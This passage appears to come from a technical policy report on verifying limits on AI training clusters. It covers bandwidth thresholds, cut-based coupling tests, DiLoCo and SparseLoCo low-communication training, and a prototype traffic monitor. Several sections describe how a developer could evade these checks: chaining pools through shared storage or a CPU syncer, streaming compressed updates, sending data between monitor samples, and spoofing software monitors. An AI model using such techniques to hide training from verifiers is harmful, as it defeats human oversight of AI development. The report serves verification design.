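If scale-across links count too, A1, A2 and B form one unit of 180,000. But industry definitions differ on whether the 1 km link between A1 and A2 is scale-out or scale-across. NVIDIA's *How to Connect Distributed Data Centers Into Large AI Factories* starts scale-across at 500 meters, so the link qualifies. In the slides *Ethernet fabrics for AI Networking*, Broadcom engineer Niranjan Vaidya gives typical round-trip times of under 15 microseconds for scale-out and milliseconds for scale-across (Vaidya 2026). Light takes 10 microseconds to travel from A1 to A2 and back, which puts the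 link closer to the scale-out range. AMD uses "scale-out" for traffic between data centers as well. A rule that borrows these terms therefore needs to add its own boundary, such as the wall of a building or a distance in meters.

It is safer to count any path that can carry training traffic between chips, whatever its owner calls it, and to use a threshold to decide which paths to exclude. Counting every link would bring in the front-end network and, through it, storage systems, users and eventually the public internet. But according to *Introducing Virgo Network, Google's scale-out AI data center fabric* (Siman-Tov and Singh, 2026), Google's front-end network, Jupiter, also connects multiple sites for very large training runs, so a rule that excluded front-end networks by name would miss those links.

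### Per link, per chip or across a cut

The simplest threshold applies to each link separately, but manufacturers divide the same bandwidth into links of different speeds. AMD's Helios gives each chip 72 scale-up links of 200 Gbit/s (ServeTheHome, 2026). NVIDIA divides its scale-up bandwidth among 36 links per GPU (chuanli11, *Vera Rubin NVL72*, 2026), which makes 400 Gbit/s each. A threshold of 300 Gbit/s per link, one reading of the Commerce proposal, would exclude the fastest network in AMD's rack but include the scale-out network, which is slower overall but has 800 Gbit/s ports.

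Operators can also change a link's bandwidth. One of NVIDIA's new switches can run as 128 ports of 800 Gbit/s or 512 ports of 200 Gbit/s. The second configuration puts every port below 300 Gbit/s without changing the switch's total capacity. Broadcom's Jericho 4 combines four 800 Gbit/s ports into one logical port of 3.2 Tbit/s (The Next Platform, *Broadcom Stretches Switching Across Datacenters With Jericho 4*).

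A per-chip threshold avoids this problem by adding up all of a chip's links on a network. But drafters can't just copy the total from a product page. NVIDIA lists 0.45 terabytes per second of "networking bandwidth" per Rubin GPU, counting both directions, or 1.8 Tbit/s each way. That equals the GPU's 1.6 Tbit/s of scale-out bandwidth plus its quarter share of the front-end port, so the figure probably combines two networks.

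A chip's port speed also doesn't determine how fast it can send data to another building, because many chips may share a route with less capacity than their ports combined. Engineers describe this with a subscription ratio, which AMD's *Reference Cluster Design Architecture* (2025) defines as the ratio of demand from below to capacity above. AMD recommends 16 percent more capacity than demand inside a cluster. Between a building's network and its aggregation layer, Meta typically has about 4.5 times more demand than capacity, a ratio of 4.5 to 1. At that ratio, a Rubin GPU with 1.6 Tbit/s of scale-out bandwidth would have about 356 Gbit/s for traffic leaving the building if all the other GPUs were also sending at full rate.

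A cut-based threshold measures the bottleneck directly. If $S$ and $T$ are two groups of chips and $c_{ij}$ is the capacity of the links between member $i$ of one group and member $j$ of the other, the capacity across the cut is

$$C(S,T) = \sum_{i \in S}\sum_{j \in T} c_{ij}$$

Dividing by the number of chips in the smaller group gives the bandwidth per chip across the cut:

$$b(S,T) = \frac{C(S,T)}{\min(n_S, n_T)}$$

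Suppose 139 links of 800 Gbit/s connect A1 to B. Together they carry 111.2 Tbit/s, the capacity that DriveNets announced for WhiteFiber. The three measures give very different results:

| Measure | Value for A1 and B | Over 25 Gbit/s? | Over 300 Gbit/s? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per link | 800 Gbit/s | Yes | Yes |
| Total across the cut | 111,200 Gbit/s | Yes | Yes |
| Per chip across the cut | 7.5 Gbit/s | No | No |

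These answers are the same at the treaty's threshold of 25 Gbit/s and Commerce's 300 Gbit/s, but they reverse when the measure changes. Measuring bandwidth per chip across a cut fits the question best because it relates the size of the connection to the amount of hardware that depends on it. However, 25 Gbit/s per chip may be too high, since low-communication training needs much less. A threshold based on today's equipment could classify pools as separate when they can still train together.

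The verifier also needs to count every link across the cut, or the total will be too low. Large networks often consist of several parallel planes, each with its own switches, and a chip can send through all of them at once. A verifier who inspected one plane in four would find only a quarter of the capacity. The verifier also needs to know whether a bandwidth figure covers one direction or both. Google reports 47 Pbit/s between the two halves of a 134,000-chip cluster on Virgo, its new scale-out network. At 400 Gbit/s each, half the chips could send only 26.8 Pbit/s, so Google has probably added both directions together.

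### Installed, configured and used capacity

A rule could apply its threshold to a link's installed, configured or used capacity. Installed capacity is what the ports, cables and optical parts could carry. Configured capacity is what the operator has switched on, and used capacity is what the link carried over some period.

Installed capacity is the hardest for an operator to change, since an increase usually requires new equipment or cables. But it can include links that nobody uses for training, such as spare fiber. NVIDIA claims that its customers can reallocate network equipment between traffic inside a data center and traffic between data centers, because the same hardware serves both. If so, an operator with enough fiber could increase the capacity between A1 and B on short notice without new switches. A verifier who counts only configured capacity could miss that.

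Used capacity shows past traffic, but averages are misleading. Siman-Tov and Singh describe training traffic as millisecond-long bursts at the full speed of the line. In Epoch AI's design, the gradients occupy the link between sites for about 190 milliseconds of each 4.8-second step. If the operator reads a counter once a minute, it would show the link 4 percent busy. An inspector might mistake the link for a backup line, even though the training run depends on its full 6 Pbit/s.

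Which measure of capacity to use depends on the developer's claim. A developer who claims that A1 and B *cannot* train together has to show that installed capacity is low. A developer who claims that they *did not* train together last month needs records of use, and low installed capacity would also support that claim. Configured capacity alone is weak evidence for either claim, because an operator can change it before and after an inspection.

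### How shared storage can join separate pools

Suppose the developer keeps its training data in a storage system rented from the company behind share C. Pools A1, C and D each have a 400 Gbit/s link to the system and no other links. Pool D has 6,000 H100-equivalents and belongs to another customer. The rule, like the Commerce proposal, treats machines as one unit if they are "transitively connected" at more than 300 Gbit/s.

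To find the unit that contains A1, a verifier lists every link above the threshold and follows the list outward:

1. From A1, the only link leads to the storage system.
2. From the storage system, further links lead to C and D.
3. C and D have no links to anything new, so the search stops.

The unit consists of A1, C, D and the storage system, and totals 70,000 H100-equivalents. Pool D is in the developer's cluster only because its owner rented space on the same disks.

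One fix is to forbid chains that pass through a machine without AI chips, with an exception for switches, which have no AI chips but join the servers inside A1 into one unit. The rule would then have to distinguish a switch, which forwards data immediately, from a storage server, which keeps it. That leaves a loophole, because pools can train together through a storage system. A1 could save its update there for C to read, and C could do the same for A1.

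The update for a trillion parameters at 16 bits each is 16 terabits, which takes 40 seconds to write to storage over a 400 Gbit/s link and another 40 seconds to read. That is far too slow for an exchange at every step, but an exchange once an hour would add only about 2 percent to the training time. Storage is also becoming a faster route. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) explains that Google's latest training chips can exchange data with storage without going through the server's main processor.

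The per-chip cut offers a better way to stop the chain. A set of pools $U$ would be one unit only if every way of dividing it in two left enough bandwidth for each chip in the smaller part, where $\tau$ is the threshold:

$$\min_{S \subset U} \frac{C(S,\,U \setminus S)}{\min(n_S,\,n_{U \setminus S})} \geq \tau$$

In the storage example, a single 400 Gbit/s link connects C's 990 GPUs to the rest, which is 0.4 Gbit/s per chip. The test therefore excludes C at any threshold above that, without a special rule about disks. The test also limits long chains. Suppose ten pools of 1,000 chips are joined in a row by 100 Tbit/s links, and the threshold is 25 Gbit/s per chip. Any two neighbors pass, at 100 Gbit/s per chip. All ten together fail, because the middle link serves 5,000 chips on each side, or 20 Gbit/s per chip.

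This test can produce overlapping units. The first nine pools in the row pass and so do the last nine, with eight pools in both sets. The rule would have to specify which set to attest, or allow both. The calculation is easy for a few pools, since four can be divided into two groups in only seven ways, but it quickly becomes laborious as the network grows.

### Equipment that fits more than one category

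Ethernet, the most common standard for data center networks, is now used for front-end, scale-up and scale-out links. Fierce Network's *AMD's Helios bets AI networking on open Ethernet* reports that all three networks in AMD's rack run on it. NVIDIA still uses its own NVLink for scale-up, but its front-end card contains the same type of network chip as its scale-out card. A rule that identified training links by protocol would therefore work for some of NVIDIA's links but hardly any of AMD's.

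Optical links weaken the assumption that scale-up stays within a rack. Copper cables carry scale-up speeds for only a few meters, which is one reason many scale-up networks end at the rack. AMD, Broadcom and NVIDIA have joined Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to define a common optical link for scale-up networks, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD, Broadcom, and Nvidia join hyperscalers to define optical scale-up interconnect*. The link starts at 200 Gbit/s in each direction, and the group aims for 3.2 Tbit/s per fiber. The specification is for short distances, so it won't turn A1 and A2 into one scale-up network. But it could extend NVIDIA's and AMD's scale-up networks over many racks, as Google has already done with its own.

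Long-distance equipment has become harder to recognize too. Switches for long routes traditionally had deep buffers, which are large memories that hold data when a line is congested, and Meta uses them between regions for this reason. But AMD's reference designs also include deep-buffer switches inside a single large cluster, and NVIDIA sells long-distance equipment without deep buffers. The presence or absence of deep-buffer switches therefore doesn't show whether any links leave the building.

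Sales claims also don't establish what the equipment can do at a particular distance. NVIDIA writes that its technology connects data centers over any distance without loss of performance, but the test it reports was at 10 km. In that test, its equipment moved up to 1.9 times as much data as ordinary Ethernet in an operation that combines values from many GPUs. Electronics360's *Broadcom ships Jericho4 to scale AI across data centers* (2025) reports that Broadcom's Jericho 4 supports training traffic over more than 100 km, but Site B is 1,000 km away.

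### Evidence of what a link does

| Evidence | What it can show | What can change without rewiring |
|---|---|---|
| Port and connector type | Whether a port belongs to a scale-up network | The speed of a port, and how many logical ports it forms |
| Cabling | Which devices could exchange data, and which fibers leave the building | Nothing with fixed cables; the whole layout behind an optical switch |
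| Switch configuration | Which routes are open at the moment | Almost everything |
| Traffic counters | How much data moved, and when | Future use of the link |
| Round-trip time | The greatest possible distance between two devices | An operator can add delay but cannot beat the speed of light |

An inspector can use connectors to distinguish networks that share a protocol. AMD's scale-up network uses Ethernet, but its links run through a cable cartridge at the back of the rack, according to a product brief from AMD (2026), so an inspector can tell them from the scale-out ports by sight. Scale-out and front-end ports are harder to tell apart, so the inspector has to follow the cables to the switches.

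Cabling is strong evidence except where it runs through an optical circuit switch, which redirects light from one fiber to another. Google uses these switches in its pods to form groups of chips of any size or shape. According to Lockwood's notes, the switch in an older pod of 4,096 TPUs rearranges blocks of 64 chips in ten seconds. The inspector would find the same fibers in the same sockets before and after. A cautious verifier would therefore count every connection the switch *could* make and treat the current layout as a setting that can change.

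Traffic counters can reveal a training run because synchronized groups send large amounts of data at regular intervals. Switches must record traffic over very short intervals for this pattern to appear. Google monitors its network at intervals below a millisecond, and NVIDIA's scale-up switches also report detailed traffic data, so some systems already collect the necessary measurements. Meta encrypts traffic between regions, which hides its content but not its volume or timing.

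Timing can also test a claim about distance. If two devices answer each other within 15 microseconds, at most 1.5 km of fiber separates them, so one cannot be in A1 while the other is at site B. A slow answer proves much less, because congestion or deliberate delay could make a neighboring building look far away. Whenever a connection starts, NVIDIA's long-distance system also determines whether both devices are in the same data center, which it uses to control congestion. A verifier could use this information only if the operator kept it and the equipment signed it.

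Current network cards can sign only a little of this evidence. NVIDIA lists device attestation among the features of its scale-out card, which would let the card prove its identity and firmware to a verifier. Attestation doesn't identify the device at the other end of the cable or rule out an unlisted second card.

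## Testing whether separate pools of chips can train one model

A verifier who has measured the link between two pools still has to judge whether the pools could train one model over it. A coupling criterion is a test that settles this question. The thresholds of 300 and 25 Gbit/s are examples, but neither was calculated from what training needs, which depends on how the pools divide the work and how often they exchange results.

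### The bandwidth that two pools need

Suppose two pools train one model by data parallelism, so that each holds a complete copy. At every exchange, a pool sends an update with one value per parameter and receives the other pool's update. The average bandwidth it needs in each direction is

$$R = \frac{N\,b}{T\,H\,c}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $b$ the bits per value, $T$ the seconds per step, $H$ the number of steps between exchanges and $c$ the compression factor. In ordinary data parallelism the pools exchange uncompressed gradients at every step, so $H$ and $c$ are both 1. For a model with one trillion parameters, 16-bit values and 30-second steps,

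$$R = \frac{10^{12} \times 16}{30} \approx 533 \text{ Gbit/s}$$

| Method | Total bandwidth needed | Over 300 Gbit/s? | Over 25 Gbit/s? | Per GPU in A1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange at every step | 533 Gbit/s | Yes | Yes | 36 Mbit/s |
| Exchange every 100 steps | 5.3 Gbit/s | No | No | 0.36 Mbit/s |
| Exchange every 100 steps, compressed 150-fold | 36 Mbit/s | No | No | 0.0024 Mbit/s |

If the thresholds apply to the total bandwidth between two pools, both catch ordinary data parallelism and both miss low-communication training. With compression, the requirement even falls below a typical home upload speed, which Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts at around 60 Mbit/s. (A home computer could not hold a trillion parameters, but a data center with an equally slow connection could.)

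If the thresholds apply per chip, they miss ordinary data parallelism too. Dividing 533 Gbit/s among the 14,850 Rubin GPUs in A1 gives 36 Mbit/s each, about 1/700 of the treaty's 25 Gbit/s. The hypothetical 111.2 Tbit/s link between A1 and B also falls below both thresholds per GPU, yet it could carry the whole 16-terabit update in 0.14 seconds, a negligible pause in a 30-second step. Bandwidth per chip across a cut may still be the right quantity to measure, but a useful threshold would have to be hundreds of times lower.

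The step time is the least certain input. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so if A1 and B run at 40 percent of their peak speed, they process about 240 million tokens in a 30-second step. Epoch AI gives a batch size of 63 million tokens for DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model. With batches that small, a step would last 8 seconds, and the three requirements would rise to 2 Tbit/s, 20 Gbit/s and 135 Mbit/s. The last two would still be below 25 Gbit/s.

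The formula also assumes that the pools keep computing during an exchange, so the exchange can take the whole interval. If they have to stop and wait, keeping them computing for a share $u$ of the time requires a link faster by a factor of $u/(1-u)$, which is 19 when $u$ is 95 percent. Epoch AI's design for 23 power plants, for example, calls for 6 Pbit/s so that the chips wait only briefly, although its gradient traffic averages 240 Tbit/s.

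Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, simulated the bandwidth needed to train a 671-billion-parameter model with 20-second steps, for which the formula gives 537 Gbit/s. They found that ordinary data parallelism needs 324 Gbit/s to keep the chips computing half the time and 687 Gbit/s to keep them computing 95 percent of the time. With an exchange every 100 steps, the figures fell to 4.3 and 72 Gbit/s. At high utilization, this cut the required bandwidth only about 10-fold, because the chips still had to wait for each large transfer. To get the full 100-fold reduction, a developer has to spread each transfer over time.

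Training across more pools takes somewhat more bandwidth. If $M$ pools pass their updates around a ring, each sends $2(M-1)/M$ times as much data as in the two-pool case. For the three pools A1, A2 and B, that is a third more, or 711 Gbit/s.

### Why distance does not keep pools apart

Light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel from A1 to B. If the pools exchange gradients once every 30 seconds, this delay lengthens each step by less than 0.1%, even if the data makes the trip several times. If they exchange gradients only every 100 steps, the delay is negligible.

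Tensor parallelism is far more sensitive to delay. If a developer used a common form of it to split every layer of an 80-layer model between A1 and B, the chips would combine their results four times per layer for each portion of the batch, twice while computing the output and twice while computing the gradient. Each portion would therefore need 320 exchanges of at least 5 milliseconds, or at least 1.6 seconds in total. With 20 portions in the batch, the delays would add at least 32 seconds and more than double the length of the step. A link with more bandwidth would not remove these delays, because signals cannot travel faster than light.

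Developers avoid the delay of splitting individual layers across pools by keeping tensor parallelism inside each pool and using data parallelism between pools. A long round-trip time therefore rules out efficient sharing of individual layers between two pools, but the pools could still be training the same model.

### Training with rare exchanges

The best-known method of low-communication training is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. It works as follows:

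1. Every pool starts with the same parameters.
2. Each pool trains alone for $H$ steps on its own share of the data, using an ordinary training algorithm (the inner optimizer).
3. Each pool subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The difference is its outer gradient.
4. The pools average their outer gradients.
5. A second algorithm, the outer optimizer, uses the average to update the starting parameters. Every pool takes a copy of the result and begins again.

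For pool $m$ out of $M$, with parameters $\theta$, the third and fourth steps are

$$\Delta_m = \theta^{(t-H)} - \theta_m^{(t)}, \qquad \Delta = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \Delta_m$$

The outer optimizer normally uses momentum, meaning it continues partly in the direction of earlier updates. This improves the model considerably. Unlike ordinary data parallelism, DiLoCo does not reproduce the calculation of a single machine, because the copies diverge between exchanges. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether the resulting model is as good.

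DiLoCo cuts total traffic by a factor of $H$, but each exchange still involves the whole model at once, which creates a burst of traffic. Streaming DiLoCo (2025) removes these bursts by dividing the parameters into fragments and sending them at different times. A pool can also keep training for a few steps while a fragment is in transit. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) used 24 fragments and exchanged each one every 24 steps, so one fragment left each pool at every step. An observer of the link would see a small, steady flow instead of a burst every few minutes.

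Both versions still require all the pools to keep the same pace. Decoupled DiLoCo drops this requirement by adding a coordinating program, the syncer:

1. Each pool trains without waiting for the others and tells the syncer how many steps and tokens it has processed.
2. When a fragment is due, the syncer waits for a minimum number of pools to report. In most of the experiments the minimum was one, and the syncer gave the others a short grace period if there was time to spare.
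3. The syncer collects the fragment from the pools that reported, gives more weight to those that processed more data, and applies the outer optimizer.
4. It sends the new fragment to all the pools, and each overwrites its own copy when the fragment arrives.

The syncer runs on ordinary processors, and the pools normally communicate only with it. An attestation that listed every link between AI chips could therefore omit the only path between two pools. A rule that ended a cluster at any machine without AI chips would also exclude that path.

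The set of chips can also change during a run. Douillard, Rush and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model on four pools, increasing to as many as 16 for half of the computation. Compared with using four pools throughout, the run took 62 percent of the time for the same total computation and produced a model of about the same quality. A list of chips attested on the first day would have omitted three quarters of those in use at the peak.

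Another variant, *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, doesn't require the pools to synchronize to exactly the same model. Each pool mixes its model with those of only some of the others, partly while it continues to compute. In tests on models of up to a billion parameters, this method kept the chips busier than DiLoCo did, and training progress ranged from comparable to nearly equal. Two pools could therefore belong to the same run without ever exchanging data directly.

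### Compressing what the pools exchange

Developers can reduce traffic further by making each update smaller. Quantization rounds the values to fewer bits, and sparsification sends only some of them. Both discard information, but error feedback recovers much of it by saving the discarded part for later exchanges.

Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, combined all three with DiLoCo's rare exchanges in a method called SparseLoCo. At each exchange, a pool does the following:

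1. It computes its outer gradient $\Delta_t$ and adds the leftovers $e_{t-1}$ from earlier exchanges, multiplied by a factor $\beta$ of 0.95.
2. It divides the result into blocks of 4,096 values and selects the $k$ largest in each block, ignoring their signs.
3. It rounds the selected values to 2 bits each and sends them with their positions.
4. It keeps the difference between the full result and what it sent as the new leftovers.

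In symbols, with Top-$k$ for the selection and $Q$ for the rounding,

$$a_t = \beta\,e_{t-1} + \Delta_t, \qquad \hat{\Delta}_t = Q(\text{Top-}k(a_t)), \qquad e_t = a_t - \hat{\Delta}_t$$

A value that is too small to send this time stays in the leftovers. If later updates push it in the same direction, it grows until the pool selects it. The leftovers also have much of the same effect as DiLoCo's outer momentum, so SparseLoCo omits the momentum.

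Sarfi and colleagues trained a 512-million-parameter model across eight pools that exchanged data every 15 steps. Their method, SparseLoCo, sent about 3 percent of the values and reached a loss of 2.70 (loss measures prediction error, so lower is better). Ordinary training reached 2.69, and DiLoCo with 8-bit values reached 2.76. A SparseLoCo pool sent 17 megabytes 163 times, whereas ordinary training sent about a gigabyte 2,445 times, roughly 890 times as much data in total.

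Heavy rounding does more damage without error feedback. Douillard, Rush and colleagues found that rounding outer gradients from 16 to 4 bits raised the loss of a 2-billion-parameter model by only 0.09 percent, but rounding them to 2 bits raised it by 32 percent.

The 150-fold compression in the worked example comes from the largest model trained with SparseLoCo. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) selected 64 of the 4,096 values in each block and reported a reduction of more than 146 times. Each selected value took 2 bits plus 12 bits for its position, so a block came to 896 bits. That is 146 times smaller than the full block at 32 bits per value, but only 73 times smaller than at 16 bits. For a trillion parameters at 16 bits, this scheme would therefore need about 73 Mbit/s rather than 36, though both figures are hundreds of times below 25 Gbit/s.

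### What the experiments found

| Experiment | Parameters | Pools | Steps between exchanges | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo scaling laws | 2.4 billion | 2, 4 or 8 | 30 | Loss 0.1% lower, 0.3% higher or 1.1% higher than in ordinary training |
| DiLoCo scaling laws | 10 billion | 2 or 4 | 30 | Loss 0.19% lower or 0.29% higher than in ordinary training |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Up to 14 | 100 | No matched comparison |
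| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | Varied during the run | 30 | Better than Llama 2 70B on some tests, worse on others |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | 9 billion | 8 | 24 | Text score 68.0 against 67.8 in ordinary training; image score 55.3 against 56.2 |

The best evidence on quality comes from Charles and colleagues, because they trained the same models on the same amount of data with and without DiLoCo. At 35 million parameters, the smallest size they tested, using eight pools raised the loss by 3.9 percent. The penalty shrank at every larger size, and with two pools it disappeared. But DiLoCo also beat ordinary training when it ran on a single pool, so the improvement comes from the outer optimizer and not from dividing the work. They also tested intervals of up to 300 steps between synchronizations and found that longer intervals increased the loss, though less for larger models.

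These small percentages matter because a developer needs a lot of computation to reduce the loss even slightly. Epoch AI calculates from the same results that going from one pool to eight is like losing a third of the training compute. By extrapolation, it estimates that training across 10,000 pools would take six times as much computation to reach the same quality. An evader with thousands of tiny nodes would therefore need far more computation, while a developer with two or three large sites would need little or no extra.

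INTELLECT-1 showed that DiLoCo works over the public internet. Its contributors used up to 112 H100 chips and rounded their updates to 8 bits. According to Epoch AI, they trained independently for about 38 minutes at a time, then synchronized for 7 minutes. Moving 10 billion 8-bit values in 7 minutes takes about 190 Mbit/s, less than a hundredth of the treaty's threshold. Epoch AI judges the finished model to be about as capable as a conventionally trained one with a similar amount of computation.

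Covenant-72B went further because anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips could join, and participants came and went during the run. Each participant uploaded its updates to a commercial storage service, and the others downloaded them. Pools can therefore train together through storage in practice. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the model scored 67.1 percent and Meta's Llama 2 70B scored 65.6. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Covenant-72B scored 80.6 and Llama 2 70B scored 84.3. Lidin and colleagues caution that the models differ in their data and training methods. Llama 2 also dates from 2023, so matching it shows that the method works at 72 billion parameters, but not that it works without any loss of quality.

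*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight pools of chips in four regions of the United States, using 2 to 5 Gbit/s of bandwidth, which existing internet connections between data centers can provide. The run was about as fast as one with all the chips in the same data center, while ordinary data parallelism over the same connections was more than 10 to 20 times slower. The researchers call the comparison with data parallelism somewhat contrived, since a company planning a large synchronized run would reserve more bandwidth. They also acknowledge that another group, Acker and colleagues, found its own version of DiLoCo worse than ordinary training.

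Nvidia's test between two data centers 1,000 km apart used a 340-billion-parameter model, larger than any of these. At 16 bits each, its gradients total 5.4 terabits. The hypothetical link from A1 to B, also 1,000 km long, would take 49 milliseconds to send them, plus 5 milliseconds for the signal to arrive. Developers with a good fiber connection may therefore have no reason to use low-communication methods.

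### How far this is from frontier scale

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest models trained over the internet had used about 1,000 times less computation than frontier models such as Grok 4. Covenant-72B did not close the gap. Based on its 72 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion training tokens, it used about $4.8 \times 10^{23}$ operations, which is within the range Epoch AI had already given for earlier runs. The network that trained it delivered roughly 300 times less useful computation per second than Microsoft's Atlanta site could. The computation used in internet training had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier training. At those rates, internet training would catch up in five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that volunteers and small companies can gather enough chips this decade.

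Most of this gap reflects who has used the methods rather than what the methods can do. The developer with A1 and B already owns 120,000 H100-equivalents and wouldn't have to recruit anyone. Its main uncertainty is whether model quality holds up at a larger scale. The largest controlled comparison by Charles and colleagues used a model with 10 billion parameters, a hundredth of the size of the one in the worked example, and Google's experiments used on the order of a thousand chips. The trend with model size is favorable, but nobody has published a frontier model trained this way. A verifier should treat low-communication training between a few large sites as plausible but unproven at full scale.

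### A prototype of an interconnect limit

Fixed sets made from existing chips depend on slow links between groups of chips. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) built a small prototype of such an interconnect limit, described in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*. MIRI's Aaron Scher supervised their work, which was part of a research program. They connected two servers, each with two Nvidia A100 chips, by a 100 Gbit/s Ethernet link. A monitoring program on each server counted the data that passed between them.

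| Work on the two servers | Traffic between them |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2 to 3 GB/s on average |
| DiLoCo, exchange every 500 steps | Almost nothing, with bursts of 0.15 to 0.20 GB/s |
| Answering text requests | About 10 kB/s on average |
| Generating images | Peaks of about 700 kB/s |

Sarbakysh and Moskvin set an alarm for traffic above 1 MB/s (8 Mbit/s). Every training run set it off, including the DiLoCo run, which had reduced total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. Text, image and video generation stayed below the limit, except when the servers first loaded a model. They also concluded that a hard cap of 1 MB/s would keep the training runs from finishing in a reasonable time.

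The gap between training and inference (running a finished model) is probably smaller than these figures suggest. The ordinary training runs split each model across both servers, which had to exchange parameters as well as gradients and so produced more traffic than plain data parallelism would. The DiLoCo run used the simplest version of the method, sending uncompressed updates in bursts. A 16-bit update for its 8-billion-parameter model is 16 gigabytes, which Covenant-72B's compression would reduce to about 220 megabytes. If the servers streamed that amount evenly, and 500 steps took longer than four minutes, the traffic would stay below 1 MB/s.

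A trillion-parameter model would be harder to hide. With the same compression, an update takes 7.6 hours to send at 1 MB/s, which is long enough for about 900 training steps of 30 seconds each. According to Epoch AI, DiLoCo's inventors found only a small loss of quality with intervals of up to 500 steps between updates, so an interval of 900 would probably reduce quality somewhat more.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge several weaknesses in the prototype. The tests used only four chips and small models, so they are weak evidence about production systems, which often spread one model over dozens of chips in many servers. The monitor sampled traffic only every 15 seconds, so an evader could send data between samples until the total passed 2 gigabytes in an hour and triggered a second alarm. It also watched only the main network card and the connections inside each server. The most serious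 weakness is that the monitor was software running on the prover's own machines, which makes it "trivially spoofable" because the prover could report false numbers. A real system would need signed evidence that the monitor covers every link and that nobody has altered its figures.

Reinforcement learning is a further problem because most of the work is generating answers, which looks like inference. Epoch AI describes a run called INTELLECT-2, in which more than 800 nodes generated answers for a 32-billion-parameter model. These nodes used four times as much compute as the training nodes. This kind of training works even if the generating nodes' copy of the model is a few steps out of date. They mainly send text and receive new parameters. Any practical limit on traffic would have to make an exception for loading models, and that exception could let these new parameters through as well. Sarbakysh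 and Moskvin leave reinforcement learning to future work, along with LoRA, which trains only a small number of additional parameters and so produces much smaller updates.

### Comparing coupling criteria

A coupling criterion can err by joining pools that work separately or by splitting pools that train together. Suppose pools A1 and B train one model, exchanging compressed data every 100 steps. A2 serves a finished model to users and copies backups to B at an average of 5 Gbit/s. C does unrelated work and has only a slow connection to the others. The correct training unit is A1 and B, which together have 120,000 H100-equivalents.

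| Criterion | Unit or units it finds | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity over 25 Gbit/s, with the fast fiber to B | A1, A2 and B | Joins A2 to the run |
| Capacity over 25 Gbit/s, with only a 10 Gbit/s line to B | A1 and A2 | Joins A2 and separates B |
| Measured traffic over 1 Gbit/s | A2 and B | Joins the wrong pair |
| Shared purpose | A1 and B | None, if the evidence is true |
| Memory or compute alone | Four separate pools | Doesn't show that A1 and B train together |

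Capacity is the easiest of these to inspect, but no capacity threshold avoids both errors. A threshold of 25 Gbit/s classifies pools that use low-communication training as separate clusters, while one of 36 Mbit/s classifies almost any two data centers with an internet connection as one cluster.

A verifier might instead require the developer to slow the links until joint training is impossible. For a pool as large as A1, that would interfere with serving users. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a modern GPU generates up to 10,000 tokens per second, at about 2 bytes each. If all 14,850 GPUs in A1 served users at that rate, the building would need 2.4 Gbit/s, more than 30 times what compressed training of a trillion-parameter model requires. A limit that allows inference but hinders joint training is more workable around a small group of chips, such as a rack, because each group needs little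 bandwidth for its users and joint training would involve hundreds of groups, which lowers the quality of the model. Even so, by the same estimate a rack of 72 GPUs would need 1.4 MB/s, which is above the prototype's limit.

Measured traffic is better evidence of what the pools did than the links between them, which may go unused. But backups, copies of finished models and other large transfers can look like training. Measuring traffic also misses training with compressed updates, especially if the developer streams them or sends them through a storage service that other customers use. Bursts at the end of each training step are more informative than total volume, but streaming removes them.

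Shared purpose comes closest to what a regulator of training runs wants to know, and it doesn't depend on distance, link speed or chip type. The draft treaty's third test, joint work, therefore covers cases that the other two miss, although the owner can still deny that the pools are working jointly. It can also be unclear which work belongs to a shared purpose. If A2 generated answers for reinforcement learning in A1, it would contribute to the model without computing gradients. A rule that counted only pools that update parameters would exclude A2 from the unit, whereas a rule that counted all work for the model would include it. Drafters have to choose between these rules explicitly, especially since the generating pools can use more compute than the training pools.

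A criterion based only on memory and compute is comparatively easy to check, since it requires an inventory of chips but no evidence about links. It is suitable for deciding who must register, but it cannot show which registered pools belong to one run. It also covers large pools that never train anything, such as those that only serve users, and misses nodes below the size limit, whether they are small by chance or because a developer split them deliberately. MIRI's added memory limit makes such nodes less useful, since under DiLoCo each one has to hold a whole copy of the model. Pipeline parallelism makes the memory limit less of an obstacle, because each node holds only some of the layers. Epoch AI reports that one company, Pluralis, trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way and compressed the intermediate results up to 100-fold.

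## Combining attestations from several sites into one record

A verifier who relies on evidence about links needs a map of them, whichever coupling criterion a rule adopts. Topology attestation is signed evidence of which chip connects to which. It can work across several sites, because distance doesn't affect a signature's validity and two partial maps can be joined wherever both include the same link. But the largest unit that NVIDIA describes as one attested system is a rack, and no published standard explains how to combine the evidence from separate sites.

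### Layered and composite attestation

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, uses the term "layered attestation" for the chain of start-up measurements in one device. Each stage measures the next and either signs the measurement or stores it out of the next stage's reach, so that the next stage can't alter the evidence about itself.

An AI site needs layered attestation to show what each chip is running, and composite attestation to show how the chips fit together. However, RFC 9334 doesn't specify whether every part signs its own evidence or who appraises it. Richardson, Birkholz and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy of Composite Attesters*, sorted the possibilities into classes. Four of them are plausible for a site with thousands of chips:

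| Class | Who appraises the evidence from each part | What the outside verifier receives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The outside verifier | All the signed evidence |
| 2 | The lead Attester | The lead Attester's verdicts on the parts |
| 3B | Specialist verifiers, at the outside verifier's request | All the evidence, plus the specialists' verdicts |
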